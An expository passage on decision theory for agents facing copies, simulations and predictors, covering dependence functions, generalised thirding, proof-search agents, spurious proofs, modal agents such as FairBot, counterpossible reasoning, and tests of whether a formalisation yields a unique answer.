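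One remedy is to approximate Theodora with a version that samples Dorothea's action *N* times and applies the true dependence function to the observed frequency of cooperation. If the function is continuous, the approximation becomes arbitrarily close as *N* grows, and its best policies approach those of the original problem. With large *N*, Dorothea is almost certainly one of Theodora's 2*N* simulations, but each simulation has little influence. These two effects offset each other, and cooperating remains better by about 0.8/(2*N* + 1).

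The limits of other ratifiable policies are much less informative. Cooper and colleagues add ever smaller and more frequent ripples to an approximation. It still converges to the true function, but each ripple can create new points where the ex ante value is flat, and a causal agent may accept a policy at any of them. In a simple problem with two actions, this method can make any policy the limit of ratifiable ones. Whether an unwanted policy appears as a limit may therefore depend on the modeller's choice of ripples, whereas every good sequence of approximations leads to the best policies.

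The next method needs only the slope of the dependence function at the policy the agent expects to follow, so it works if and only if the function is differentiable there. If the agent expects to always cooperate, one simulation per awakening is enough. Theodora cooperates with probability 0.95 if the simulation does and 0.53 if it doesn't. This model is wrong about larger changes in policy. If Dorothea always defected, Theodora would cooperate on 53% of awakenings in the model, but the true figure is 32%. This error doesn't affect a causal agent, which considers departing from its policy at only one point.

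The model itself now varies with the policy. Dorothea has to assume that her policy is evidence about which simulations Theodora runs, although it doesn't cause Theodora to run them.

### Generalised generalised thirding

Cooper and colleagues finally remove the simulations and keep only their effect on beliefs. Their "generalised generalised thirding" gives each dependant a weight ρ and a transformation function τ. The transformation function specifies what the dependant does, possibly at random, if the agent takes action *a* while occupying the dependant's position. Both have to match the dependence function near the agent's policy π. If the agent moves a small fraction ε of its probability towards *a*, then approximately

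new *F* = *F*(π) + ε × ρ × [τ(*a*) − *F*(π)]

The agent's credence that it is at a state is proportional to the expected number of visits to that state times the weight of the dependant there. Ordinary thirding is the case in which every weight is 1 and every dependant does what the agent does.

Transformation functions also handle relabelled actions. Suppose a twin always does the opposite of what the agent does. The twin's dependence function is 1 − *p*, and her transformation function turns "defect" into "cooperate". With a weight of 1 on each twin, the agent thinks she is equally likely to be either one. Choosing "defect" gains her 2 if she is the original agent, and 3 if she is the twin, because the twin then cooperates. The average gain is 2.5, half the ex ante advantage of 5, so she defects.

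For the medicated Dorothea, one suitable choice of weights is 0.8 for her own decision and 2 for each of Theodora's awakenings. The table compares this method with the other two under the policy of always cooperating.

| Method | Total weight or number of copies | Credence in being Dorothea | Advantage of cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *N* samples on each awakening, for large *N* | 2*N* + 1 | 1/(2*N* + 1) | about 0.8/(2*N* + 1) |
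| One simulation on each awakening | 3 | 1/3 | 0.27 |
| Generalised generalised thirding | 4.8 | 1/6 | 0.17 |

In every row, the advantage equals the slope of the ex ante value, 0.8, divided by the total weight, with a small error in the first row. The modeller can choose any weight above a certain minimum without changing which policies are ratifiable, because a larger weight comes with a proportionally weaker effect for each action.

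That freedom makes the credences hard to read as opinions about where Dorothea is. Nothing about her situation determines whether the chance that she is herself is 1/3 or 1/6. Cooper and colleagues offer one reason for an agent to identify with a prediction even when there is no simulation. Whether an entity might be "me" should perhaps depend only on how it behaves or functions, and an accurate prediction behaves exactly as the agent does. This argument is plausible for a detailed model of the agent but weaker for a predictor that relies on DNA, and it doesn't favour one set of weights over another.

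It also leaves open what the agent cares about while it occupies another position. Dorothea is selfish, and the calculation requires her to maximise the real Dorothea's payoff even if she is probably inside Theodora's reasoning. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) explicitly makes a similar assumption for a predictor that simulates a participant's thoughts in detail, assigning the simulated participant whatever payoff the real one gets. If the simulated participant received no money and cared only about its own, the chance of being simulated would give a causal agent no reason to take one box.

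A related difficulty arises when an agent can tell from her observations which twin she is, as in the red and blue rooms. A causal agent then defects, so Cooper and colleagues let her give credence to being any dependant, including one with different observations. They also extend the framework to policies that assign separate action probabilities to each observation. The agent then tests her behaviour for one observation at a time, holding the rest of the policy fixed.

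### Why the agent samples actions and not policies

A predictor that can read the agent's code might calculate the agent's action probabilities without sampling. Cooper and colleagues would not let an agent in the predictor's position apply the dependence function to whatever new policy it is considering, because this can make the best policy unratifiable.

In their example, the agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes or decline both. The predictor behaves as though it ran four simulations of the agent. If all four take the same box, it puts $3 in the other. If all four decline, it puts $3 in a box chosen at random. In every other case, it leaves both boxes empty. The best policy is to buy a box about 4.6% of the time and, when buying, to choose one of them, say box 1, 79% of the time. This earns about a cent on average.

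Suppose the agent expects to follow this policy and thinks it may be the predictor's model of itself. If it is the model and applies the dependence function directly, switching to "always take box 2" makes the predictor put the money in box 1, which the real agent is more likely to take. If it is the real agent, box 2 is also the better purchase, because the simulations favour box 1. In both cases, the agent has reason to abandon the best policy. Changing one sampled action at a time avoids this, because a single simulation can rarely make all four simulations agree.

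### Poisoned wine and shared randomness

For some discontinuous dependences, no choice of weights helps. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a demon gives the agent a bottle of wine, which it has poisoned if the agent's policy assigns any positive probability to drinking. Drinking safe wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. The best policy is never to drink.

An agent that expects to follow this policy knows that the wine is safe. If it is the real agent, it gains 1 by drinking. If it is in the demon's position, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink anyway. So the agent drinks, and the best policy isn't ratifiable.

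To avoid this result, the agent would need strange beliefs. It could give no credence to being the real agent, deny that the real agent's choice makes a difference, or give credence to a state in which the wine is poisoned, even though that state never occurs under its policy. Cooper and colleagues call a theory "faithful" if it avoids the first two faults and "fanciful" if it has the third. They prove that no faithful theory can make the best policy ratifiable here without being fanciful.

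The best policy is unratifiable only because the chance of poison jumps at zero. Suppose the chance of poison instead rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the chance of drinking, *p*, rises from 0 to 0.001. For small *p*, the ex ante value is *p* − 101,000*p*². The best policy is to drink about once in 202,000 times, and it passes the causal test. A steeper rise moves the best policy closer to zero, but the policy still passes.

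Allowing fanciful beliefs doesn't solve the general problem either. Suppose a dependant copies the agent's probability but rounds it down to a whole percentage. Cooper and colleagues show that any theory of self-locating beliefs that always makes the best policy ratifiable in problems of this kind must treat the agent's choice as making no difference whenever the agent randomises. Every randomised policy is then ratifiable, so ratifiability can't rule any of them out.

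Shared randomness causes a different failure. In another version of the two-box example, the predictor runs one simulation of the agent. If the simulation takes a box, the predictor puts $3 in the other one. If the simulation declines, the predictor puts $3 in a box at random. When the simulation and the real agent randomise independently, the best policy is to pick each box half the time, for an average gain of $0.50. When every random draw comes out the same for both, they always pick the same box, so the real agent never finds the money and the best policy is to decline.

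But an agent that expects to decline also expects the simulation to decline. Buying a box then seems to gain the agent ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 if it is real, and if it is the simulation, it has no reason not to buy. Dropping the ratifiability requirement doesn't help. Whatever the agent believes the simulation will do, at least one box has at least an even chance of holding the $3, so the agent prefers buying to declining.

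### Where a dependence function comes from

The framework takes dependence functions as given. Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave open how the dependence arises, and their ex ante value conditions on the agent's policy. If a predictor reads the agent's genes, for example, a causal agent who makes a commitment after birth can't influence the prediction and still plans to take both boxes. The framework nevertheless gives the same answer as it does for a predictor that simulates the agent. By the same reasoning, a modeller who treated the lesion in the smoking lesion problem as a dependant could get a recommendation not to smoke. The modeller therefore decides whether evidence of this kind counts when writing down the dependence functions.

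Sometimes the mechanism provides the function. If the developers in the simulation problems of Tewolde and colleagues always ran three independent tests, an agent that behaves well with probability *g* would reach deployment with probability *g*³. Other functions are stipulations. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies a predictor of accuracy α that forecasts one box with probability

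*p*(2α − 1) + 0.5(2 − 2α)

This is the copy-or-coin model with a copying probability of 2α − 1. With the $1 and $10 boxes used there, taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The learning agent consistently found the best policy, but it had full information about the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would discover such a function.

A predictor's accuracy with agents who never randomise fixes only the two ends of the function, where the chance of taking one box is 0 or 1. Suppose the 75% predictor fills the box with probability 0.75 for anyone whose chance of taking one box is at least half, and with probability 0.25 for everyone else. It is still 75% accurate with agents who don't randomise. But the best policy is now to take one box exactly half the time, which earns $750,500 on average, because the agent collects the extra $1,000 on half the occasions without reducing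 the chance of the million.

Data on how often two agents agree are even less informative. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, includes a measure of similarity based on how often two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, with a baseline of about 34.1% for two random policies. Suppose two programs both cooperate every time. The second may be a copy of the first, with *F*(*p*) = *p*, or it may cooperate whatever the first program's policy is, with *F*(*p*) = 1. They agree perfectly in both cases, but with the twins' payoffs, the first program should cooperate if the second is a copy and defect if it isn't. To choose between the two functions, a modeller has to know what the second program would do if the first had a different policy, which a record of their actual answers doesn't show.

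## When the link is a fact about computation

Someone reasoning about two programs' source code may be able to find a dependence between them that a record of their answers doesn't show. A decision tree can't represent that reasoning, because whoever draws the tree must already have decided which choice points belong together.

### A predictor that the agent can simulate

In a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent's program to the end, but it can reason about it in general terms. The agent can run the predictor's program to learn what it predicted. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more, whatever the prediction was. A predictor that works this out leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent seems to lose the $1 million because of its extra computing power.

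*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a similar game. A human and an agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human knows only that the agent is a powerful predictor, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, its best reply.

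cousin_it held that his folded trees could not capture Agent Simulates Predictor at all, because the problem is about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. The predictor has the agent's complete code, and the code settles what the agent will do. The predictor merely lacks the time to find out. On a tree, the only uncertainty comes from chance points with stated probabilities and from information sets.

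The commenter lackofcheese drew a tree for the problem anyway. The agent has one information set for each prediction, as if both boxes were transparent, which gives it four policies that don't randomise:

| If the forecast is one box | If the forecast is both boxes | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $1,000,000*x* + $1,000(1 − *x*) |
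| Take both | Take one | $1,001,000*y* |

Here *x* and *y* are the probabilities that the predictor forecasts one box when it faces an agent with the policy in that row. In the third row either forecast would be correct, and in the fourth neither would be, so the story doesn't determine *x* or *y*. Always taking one box is best unless *y* is above 1000/1001. But the first row assumes that the predictor recognises an agent who always takes one box, and a predictor with limited time might not. cousin_it replied that logical uncertainty had to be tackled directly, not left unspecified in diagrams.

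Counterfactual mugging with a digit of π in place of the coin has a related difficulty, because one branch of its tree is logically impossible. cousin_it asked how anyone could know that a second method of calculating the digit would give the same result on that branch, instead of breaking the calculator. lackofcheese suggested that the agent could exploit such a breakdown by running a proof engine in isolation, paying if the engine derived a contradiction from the digit the agent had been shown, and refusing otherwise. Whether this test would work depends on how Omega makes the impossible branch look consistent, which the tree doesn't specify.

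### The world as a program

Wei Dai's other input format, the world program, can contain the predictor's reasoning as code. He introduced it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the 2009 post that began updateless decision theory. Newcomb's problem takes a few lines:

```
def world():
    # the prediction
    opaque = 1000000 if agent() == "one" else 0
    # the real choice
    if agent() == "one":
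        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The program calls agent() in two places, and both calls must return the same answer. Wei Dai calls such effects the computational consequences of a choice. A choice also has logical consequences, which extend to programs that never call agent(). The predictor might run differently written code that always returns the same answer as agent(), or code that returns only the first bit of the agent's output. The agent can discover the link by proving how the two pieces of code are related, so the modeller doesn't have to declare that they compute the same function.

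Since world() takes no input, its code already determines its single output. *Controlling Constant Programs* points out that it is odd to speak of controlling such a program, which has no variable to adjust. Wei Dai's agent uses a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to work out the likely consequences of each of its possible outputs. He left how the subroutine works as an open problem.

### Searching for proofs

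In 2010, cousin_it described an agent that uses formal proofs instead of intuition. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* gives the procedure, which needs the source code of both agent() and world():

1. Search all proofs up to a fixed length for statements of the form "if agent() returns *a*, then world() returns *u*".
2. Find the largest *u* in those statements.
3. Return the action *a* that goes with it.

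In Newcomb's problem, the code of world() alone is enough for short proofs that returning "one" leads to 1,000,000 and that returning "both" leads to 1,000. The agent therefore returns "one".

The agent will return only one of these answers, so the statement about the other has a false antecedent, which makes it true in ordinary logic whatever its second half is. If the search could prove that agent() doesn't return "both", it could also prove that returning "both" leads to a billion dollars. The agent would then return "both", and the search would have proved something false. This can't happen if the axioms are sound, meaning that only truths can be proved from them. The agent can't use that argument to rule out "both" for itself, because it would have to prove that its own axioms are consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system that includes ordinary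 arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

The length limit must be high enough for the search to find the useful proofs, and nothing in world() determines how high that is. Without a limit, the agent needs some rule for when to stop, and it may stop at a misleading proof.

### Proofs that make themselves true

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows that the procedure can misjudge another agent's choices. Suppose the options High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and a program always returns Low. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, easily proves that the program doesn't return Med. It therefore proves that if the program returned Med, the outcome would be 3. A search that starts with the best outcome and checks Med before High will report Med as the program's best option.

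An agent can also fail in this way when it evaluates its own choices. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, action 1 pays 5 and any other action pays 10. The agent accepts any valid proof that a particular action is best and then takes that action. Another program supplies the proofs, and it looks only for a proof of this statement:

*X* = "Action 1 pays 5, and if the agent doesn't take action 1, it gets at most 5."

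If *X* has a proof, the program finds it and the agent takes action 1. The second half of *X* is then true because its antecedent is false, and the first half is true anyway. So the axioms prove "if *X* is provable, then *X*". Löb's theorem states that a system that proves this about any statement also proves the statement. *X* is therefore provable, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 when it could have had 10.

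The program that supplied this proof was malicious, but the same failure can happen by accident. Suppose the world program runs a long calculation before it pays the 10. The genuine proof that action 2 is better has to follow that calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs could then find the spurious one first. Checking proofs for validity doesn't help, since every step of the spurious proof is valid.

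### Acting against proofs about oneself

The usual repair makes it impossible for the agent's axioms to predict what the agent will do. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which develops an idea that cousin_it shared with Vladimir Nesov, the agent has access to an imaginary device that can tell whether a statement has a proof of any length. It follows three steps:

1. If the axioms prove that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action at once.
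2. Otherwise, for each action *a*, find a utility *u* such that the axioms prove "if the agent takes *a*, the world returns *u*". If some action has no such proof, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest *u*.

The first step is known as playing chicken with the universe. Suppose the axioms proved that taking one box in Newcomb's problem leads to $42. They also prove that it leads to $1,000,000, so they would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The first step would then make the agent take one box, and the axioms would have proved a falsehood. If the axioms are sound, each action has only one provable payoff, and the agent takes one box. The agent is still deterministic, but its axioms can't prove which action it will take.

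*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an algorithm that gets much the same protection from the order of its search. It starts with the best possible outcome and returns the first policy that provably leads to it. If one could prove from the axioms that the agent avoids some policy, that policy would seem to lead to the best outcome, and the agent would adopt it unless it had already found another policy with that outcome. The algorithm is safe when it evaluates its own choices, but not when it evaluates the program that always returns Low.

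One of its examples is a blackmailer who can read the agent's original code. He releases a computer virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay $100 million to stop it. The virus costs the agent $150 million if it doesn't pay. The algorithm first looks for a policy that provably leads to no loss. It chooses refusal, which meets this condition, because the blackmailer would foresee a policy of paying and release the virus. A causal agent that has already received the demand would pay.

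A commenter on cousin_it's post proposed a different repair, giving each run of the agent a small chance of acting at random. Every action then has a positive probability, so the agent can calculate the expected value conditional on taking it. But this works only if the copies act at random together. Suppose the agent normally takes both boxes, and the prediction and the real choice each have an independent 1% chance of being random. When the agent takes one box by accident, the predictor has still forecast both boxes 99.5% of the time. Taking one box then has an expected value of $5,000 and taking both has $6,000, because the accidental choice lacks the link to the prediction that the agent needed to detect. Soares and Fallenstein raise a related objection that if an agent takes its best action only when cosmic rays have damaged it, then taking that action is evidence of damage, which is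 irrelevant to whether the action is good.

Playing chicken doesn't remove every misleading conditional either. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so yields 10. If such a proof existed, Peano arithmetic could also prove that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so the agent takes action 2.

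Peano arithmetic can reproduce this argument. It proves that if the agent took action 1, the axioms would have proved their own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent, so the payoff would be 0. But almost all mathematicians believe the axioms are consistent, in which case action 1 would intuitively have had a payoff of 10. Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that proof lengths could separate genuine consequences from spurious ones. For example, one might distrust a conditional if there is a shorter proof that its antecedent is false. Here no proof of any length shows that the antecedent is false, so this test gives no reason to distrust the conditional, and the agent would have no occasion to play chicken.

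### Stronger axioms against more computing power

World programs can represent Agent Simulates Predictor, but the solution depends on how the agent and predictor reason. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* gives one of them an unlimited search and the other stronger axioms, those of ZFC (standard set theory), which prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

In one version, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length, and the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The agent always finishes within a known time, so its action can be proved in Peano arithmetic. ZFC is strong enough to prove that anything Peano arithmetic proves about the action is true. The agent can therefore prove that the predictor will forecast one box exactly when the agent takes one box, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

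In the other version, the agent and the predictor swap methods. The predictor now has a bounded search, so the agent can use its axioms to trace the predictor's steps and prove whether the opaque box is full. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, the agent proves that taking both pays $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better. The agent takes both in either case. The predictor can prove this quickly with its stronger axioms, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

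A commenter noted that the agent's axioms here can't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent is arguably right to take both boxes, but still worried that the agent proves that taking one box leads to $0 and doesn't prove that it leads to $1,000,000. *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* describes the same contest with other resources, including two finite searches with very different limits. cousin_it considered this problem slightly "unfair", meaning that the agent lacks easy proofs of what each action would lead to. He had no good account of such problems, or of prisoner's dilemmas between different programs with different payoffs.

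### Modal agents

Provability logic can determine the outcome for some pairs of different programs. In a program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced, players submit programs that can read each other's source code, and neither player can do better by submitting a different program. The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this cooperation is fragile, since adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code makes the other defect.

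FairBot instead cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Let *P* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with another FairBot. If *P* is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so the axioms prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*". *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that *P* is then provable by Löb's theorem, so both programs cooperate. With the twins' payoffs, each player gets 3 instead of 2, through the same theorem that trapped the agent with the malicious proof supplier. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends the theorem to programs with limited proof searches.

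Mihaly Barasz and colleagues generalised FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). A modal agent is a formula of provability logic, in which □*q* means "*q* is provable". If *p* and *q* stand for "the first program cooperates" and "the second program cooperates", two FairBots satisfy

*p* ↔ □*q* and *q* ↔ □*p*

The fixed-point theorem of provability logic guarantees that such equations have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, as long as each program refers to the other's action only inside a □. Without the boxes, the equations may have more than one solution or none. If each program does what the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both solutions, but if one program copies the other while the other does the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies the equations.

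One can compute the solution level by level. At each level, □*q* counts as true if *q* was true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □*q* counts as true there. After finitely many levels the values stop changing, and if the axioms are sound, the final values match what the programs do. The table gives FairBot's action first and its opponent's second, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

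| FairBot's opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| Always defects | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| Cooperates only if it can prove that FairBot defects | C, C | C, D | D, D |

In the last row, FairBot defects, but its opponent can't prove it. Such a proof would have to show that some statement has no proof, which would establish that the axioms are consistent.

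This certainty applies only to a narrow class of programs. A modal agent responds to what is provable about its opponent, so it can't run the opponent's code and react to the result. The basic framework also leaves out random choices and degrees of belief, and it assumes that each program can find any proof that exists. Each pair of programs has a unique outcome, but this doesn't determine which program a player should submit. Two FairBots are in equilibrium, but so are two programs that always defect, because neither player could gain by cooperating with a program that always defects.

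*From halting oracles to modal logic* translates cousin_it's agent and its world program into the same logic. The uniqueness theorem determines what the agent does, but not whether another action would have been better, which the designer also wants to know.

### What would follow from an impossible choice

A world program can contain a digit of π, but the proof-search agent then handles counterfactual mugging badly. Suppose paying costs $100 if the digit is odd and earns $10,000 if it is even, and the digit is odd. An agent with an unlimited search proves that the digit is odd and that paying loses $100, so it refuses. Yet if odd and even are treated as equally likely, paying is the better policy, as it was with the coin. An agent whose search stops before it reaches the digit proves neither payoff, so it has nothing to compare.

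The agent therefore seems to need probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't settled. A commenter on *What a reduction of "could" could look like* showed that such probabilities can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose action 1 pays 1,000 and action 2 pays 5, but the agent is 99% confident that if it takes action 1 it gets 1, and that if it takes action 2 it gets 5. It therefore takes action 2, and both conditionals are true, the first only because the agent doesn't take action 1. Rewarding the agent for confidence in true statements would therefore not correct its mistake.

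In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein wrote in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that there was not yet a satisfactory theory of counterfactual reasoning. They regarded proof search as more complete than drawing a graph of logical dependences, since it needs no separate method for finding the agent's copies. But they thought it far from obvious that working out the logical implications of an agent's choice was the right way to formalise counterfactual reasoning. They weren't sure it was meaningful to ask which laws of logic would fail, and what would happen to other algorithms, if a deterministic algorithm returned something other than its actual output. Their shorter paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, uses the term "counterpossibles" for counterfactuals with logically impossible antecedents.

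Philosophers have a parallel problem. On David Lewis's standard account, every counterpossible is true, which leaves an agent with no basis for preferring one impossible action to another. Logicians are still developing alternatives, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) is a recent contribution. But to work out the payoff of a particular action, an agent with valid rules for reasoning about counterpossibles would also need to know which counterpossibles about its own world are true.

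*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) avoids the impossible supposition by making the agent uncertain about what kind of world it is in. The agent starts with a probability distribution over "universes", each of which determines the agent's behaviour as well as everyone else's. When it considers an action it has no chance of taking in the actual universe, it infers that it must be in a different universe and uses the distribution to work out what else would be different there. In an embedded equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response when actions are evaluated this way. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is one such equilibrium.

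This makes the comparison well defined even for a deterministic agent, but the link must now be encoded in the starting distribution. A twin who expects to cooperate might ask what would happen if she defected. If her twin also defects in most of the universes where she defects, she expects about 2 from defecting and 3 from cooperating. If her twin still cooperates in most of them, she expects close to 5 from defecting. Both distributions can be consistent with the twins actually cooperating, so she may not be able to choose between them from her observations alone.

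## Testing whether a formalisation gives one answer

An information set, a dependence function and a starting distribution over universes each record a link that the modeller has already decided on. Wei Dai's request concerns what comes after that decision. To find out whether a proposed rule meets it, one can run the rule on small problems:

1. Complete input. Give two people the same story and the rules of the format, let them draw the tree separately, and compare the results.
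2. Existence. Look for a policy that no other policy beats by the rule's own standard.
3. Uniqueness. Find every policy the rule allows, and work out what happens if different copies follow different ones.
4. Invariance. Reorder copies that act at the same moment, rename the actions or divide the credit differently, then solve again.
5. Idle copies. Add a copy whose answer nobody uses, then solve again.
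6. Agreement over time. Solve the problem from the start and again from a later point, then compare.

A rule that fails the input, existence or uniqueness test leaves at least one copy of the agent without a definite instruction, whether or not one agrees with the rule's advice. The remaining tests compare a rule's answers to two versions of a problem, so a failure counts against the rule only if both versions should have the same answer.

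### When two trees count as the same

Two modellers rarely draw identical trees, so they need a standard for when a difference matters. Huntley and Troffaes (2011) use one for ordinary trees with a single decider in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*. Each policy that doesn't randomise yields a list of rewards, one for each possible state of the world. Two trees are strategically equivalent if these policies yield the same collection of lists in both. A rule that depends only on these lists selects the same lists in both trees.

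That standard is too loose for copies. The absent-minded driver has two deterministic policies, worth 0 and 1. A tree with a single choice between 0 and 1 is strategically equivalent to his, but its highest payoff is 1, while he can average 4/3 by randomising. The two trees should also have the same information sets (the names may differ) and the same ex ante value for every policy, including randomised ones. If the rule uses self-locating beliefs, the modellers should also compare the expected number of visits to each choice point.

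Two modellers' trees can differ without changing the recommendation. Suppose the copies in green rooms disagree. One modeller might assume that the deal is cancelled, and another that the experimenter draws one answer at random and applies it to everyone. If each copy accepts with probability *q*, the value is 6*q*¹⁸ − 26*q*² in the first tree and −20*q* in the second. Both are highest at *q* = 0, so both modellers recommend refusing. But if a third modeller assumes that one acceptance is enough for the deal to go ahead, the copies should sometimes accept. The format therefore needs an entry specifying what happens when the copies give different answers. Modellers can find such omissions by solving each other's trees and checking whether the recommendation changes.

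### A best policy that does not exist

Suppose a machine pays an agent $1 for pressing a button, unless the agent was certain to press it. If the agent presses with probability *p*, the ex ante value is *p* for every *p* below 1, and 0 at *p* = 1. For any *p* below 1, pressing with probability (1 + *p*)/2 has a higher value, so no policy maximises ex ante value.

Cooper and colleagues show that a best policy exists if the dependence functions are continuous. The possible policies form a closed range, meaning one that includes its end points, and a continuous function reaches its highest value on such a range. Every finite tree also has a best policy, because its value is a polynomial in the action probabilities and therefore continuous.

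When a function is discontinuous, whether a best policy exists can depend on the function's value at the jump. The demon's poisoned wine involves a jump at zero, and never drinking is still the best policy. Taking one box exactly half the time was the best policy with the 75% predictor that favoured anyone with at least an even chance of taking one box. If that predictor requires *more* than an even chance, the same policy earns only $250,500 instead of $750,500. A 51% chance of taking one box then earns $750,490 and a 50.1% chance earns $750,499. Moving closer to 50% always earns more, so no policy is best. The problem therefore has a solution with "at least" but not with "more than", a difference that a storyteller could easily overlook.

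One fix is to allow only a fixed list of probabilities. With whole percentages, the best probability of taking one box is 51%, and with tenths of a percent it is 50.1%. The list then partly determines the answer, so it belongs in the input, and all the copies must use the same one. Another fix is to accept any policy within a dollar of the upper limit, but many policies qualify and the copies still have to choose among them.

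Other rules can give no answer even without a jump. A driver who can't randomise has no ratifiable policy, and a proof search may end before it has found a payoff for every action.

### Ties between copies

A single decider can pick any of several equally good policies, but copies can each do so only if every combination of their picks is equally good too. In Wei Dai's coordination problem, some combinations are better than others, so the copies need a shared tie-breaking rule.

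Alphabetical order works as a tie-break only if the copies also share their labels. Suppose the second copy's buttons carry the opposite letters, and both copies adopt the first mapping on their lists, "A on input 1, B on input 2". The first copy gets input 1 and presses its A. The second gets input 2 and presses its B, which the first copy calls A. Their outputs match, so they get nothing. To avoid this, the problem description has to give each action the same name for all copies.

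A tie-break can't fix every case of multiple solutions, because ratifiable policies may differ in value, as universal acceptance and universal refusal do for causal thirders in the green rooms. Choosing the first policy on a list would make the rule give one answer, but that policy might be the one that loses $20.

Some rules return a set of policies because the agent's opinions are incomplete. *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2012) gives an example in which a fair random event determines which of two bets the agent may take. One bet wins 1 if an event *B* happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, and the other has the opposite payoffs. The agent thinks the probability of *B* is either 0.6 or 0.4 and has no opinion about which. A rule called E-admissibility allows any policy that is best under at least one of these probabilities. Two policies qualify, each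 accepting one bet and refusing the other. But once the agent knows which bet is on offer, the rule allows it to accept or refuse. If it chooses freely at that stage, it may end up with a policy of accepting both bets or refusing both, which isn't best under either probability. Copies in separate rooms, each with a different bet, could make the same mistake unless they agreed on a probability of *B*.

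### Reordering, renaming and sharing credit

The copies in green rooms answer at the same moment, so the order in which a modeller lists them should not matter. Changing the order does not affect the ex ante value, because each complete path keeps the same probability and utility. It also does not change the number of choice points.

The comparison should cover choices rather than every intermediate figure. Ending each path at the first refusal can lower a thirder's probability of heads from 90% to 50%. A causal thirder still accepts the same policies, because those policies depend on the slopes of the ex ante value, which are the same in the shorter tree.

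Renaming the actions can change a rule's answer if the rule links the agents' choices by label instead of by act. Suppose the twins in the prisoner's dilemma choose by pressing a left or right button, and left means "cooperate" for the first twin and "defect" for the second. If each assumes that both will press the same button, the first twin expects 0 from left and 5 from right, so she presses right and defects. The second expects 5 from left and 0 from right, so she presses left and also defects. Both get 2. If left had meant "cooperate" for both, the same rule would have led both to cooperate and get 3. Transformation functions avoid this problem because they link the acts themselves.

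The procedure in *Correlated decision making* gives the same answer however credit is divided, because any shares that add up to 1 give the same total. A rule that has a driver maximise only his own share fails this test, because his best policy changes with the division.

### A copy whose answer nobody uses

Suppose a fair coin decides a bet that pays 3 on heads and loses 2 on tails. The agent wakes once in either case and has to accept or refuse without seeing the coin. Accepting is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = +0.5. Because there is one waking on each side, thirders and halvers give the same probabilities, so they all accept.

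The experimenter now adds a second waking on tails. The agent doesn't remember the first one, hears the same question and gives an answer that the experimenter ignores. This changes no policy's payoff, so accepting is still worth +0.5 in advance. A thirder now gives each of the three possible wakings a probability of 1/3. If she is also a causal decision theorist, she expects her answer to gain 3 at the heads waking, lose 2 at the first tails waking and change nothing at the second:

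1/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 0 = +1/3

An evidential double halver keeps heads at one half and again gets +0.5. An evidential thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3 and assumes that she answers alike at every waking, so she gets

1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 2 = −1/3

and refuses the bet. Moving the ignored waking to the heads side reveals a failure that the original version misses:

| How the agent values accepting | One waking each | Ignored waking on tails | Ignored waking on heads |
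| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ex ante value | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Causal, thirding | +0.50 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Evidential, double halving | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Evidential, thirding | +0.50 | **−0.33** | +1.33 |
| Causal, halving | +0.50 | +1.00 | **−0.25** |

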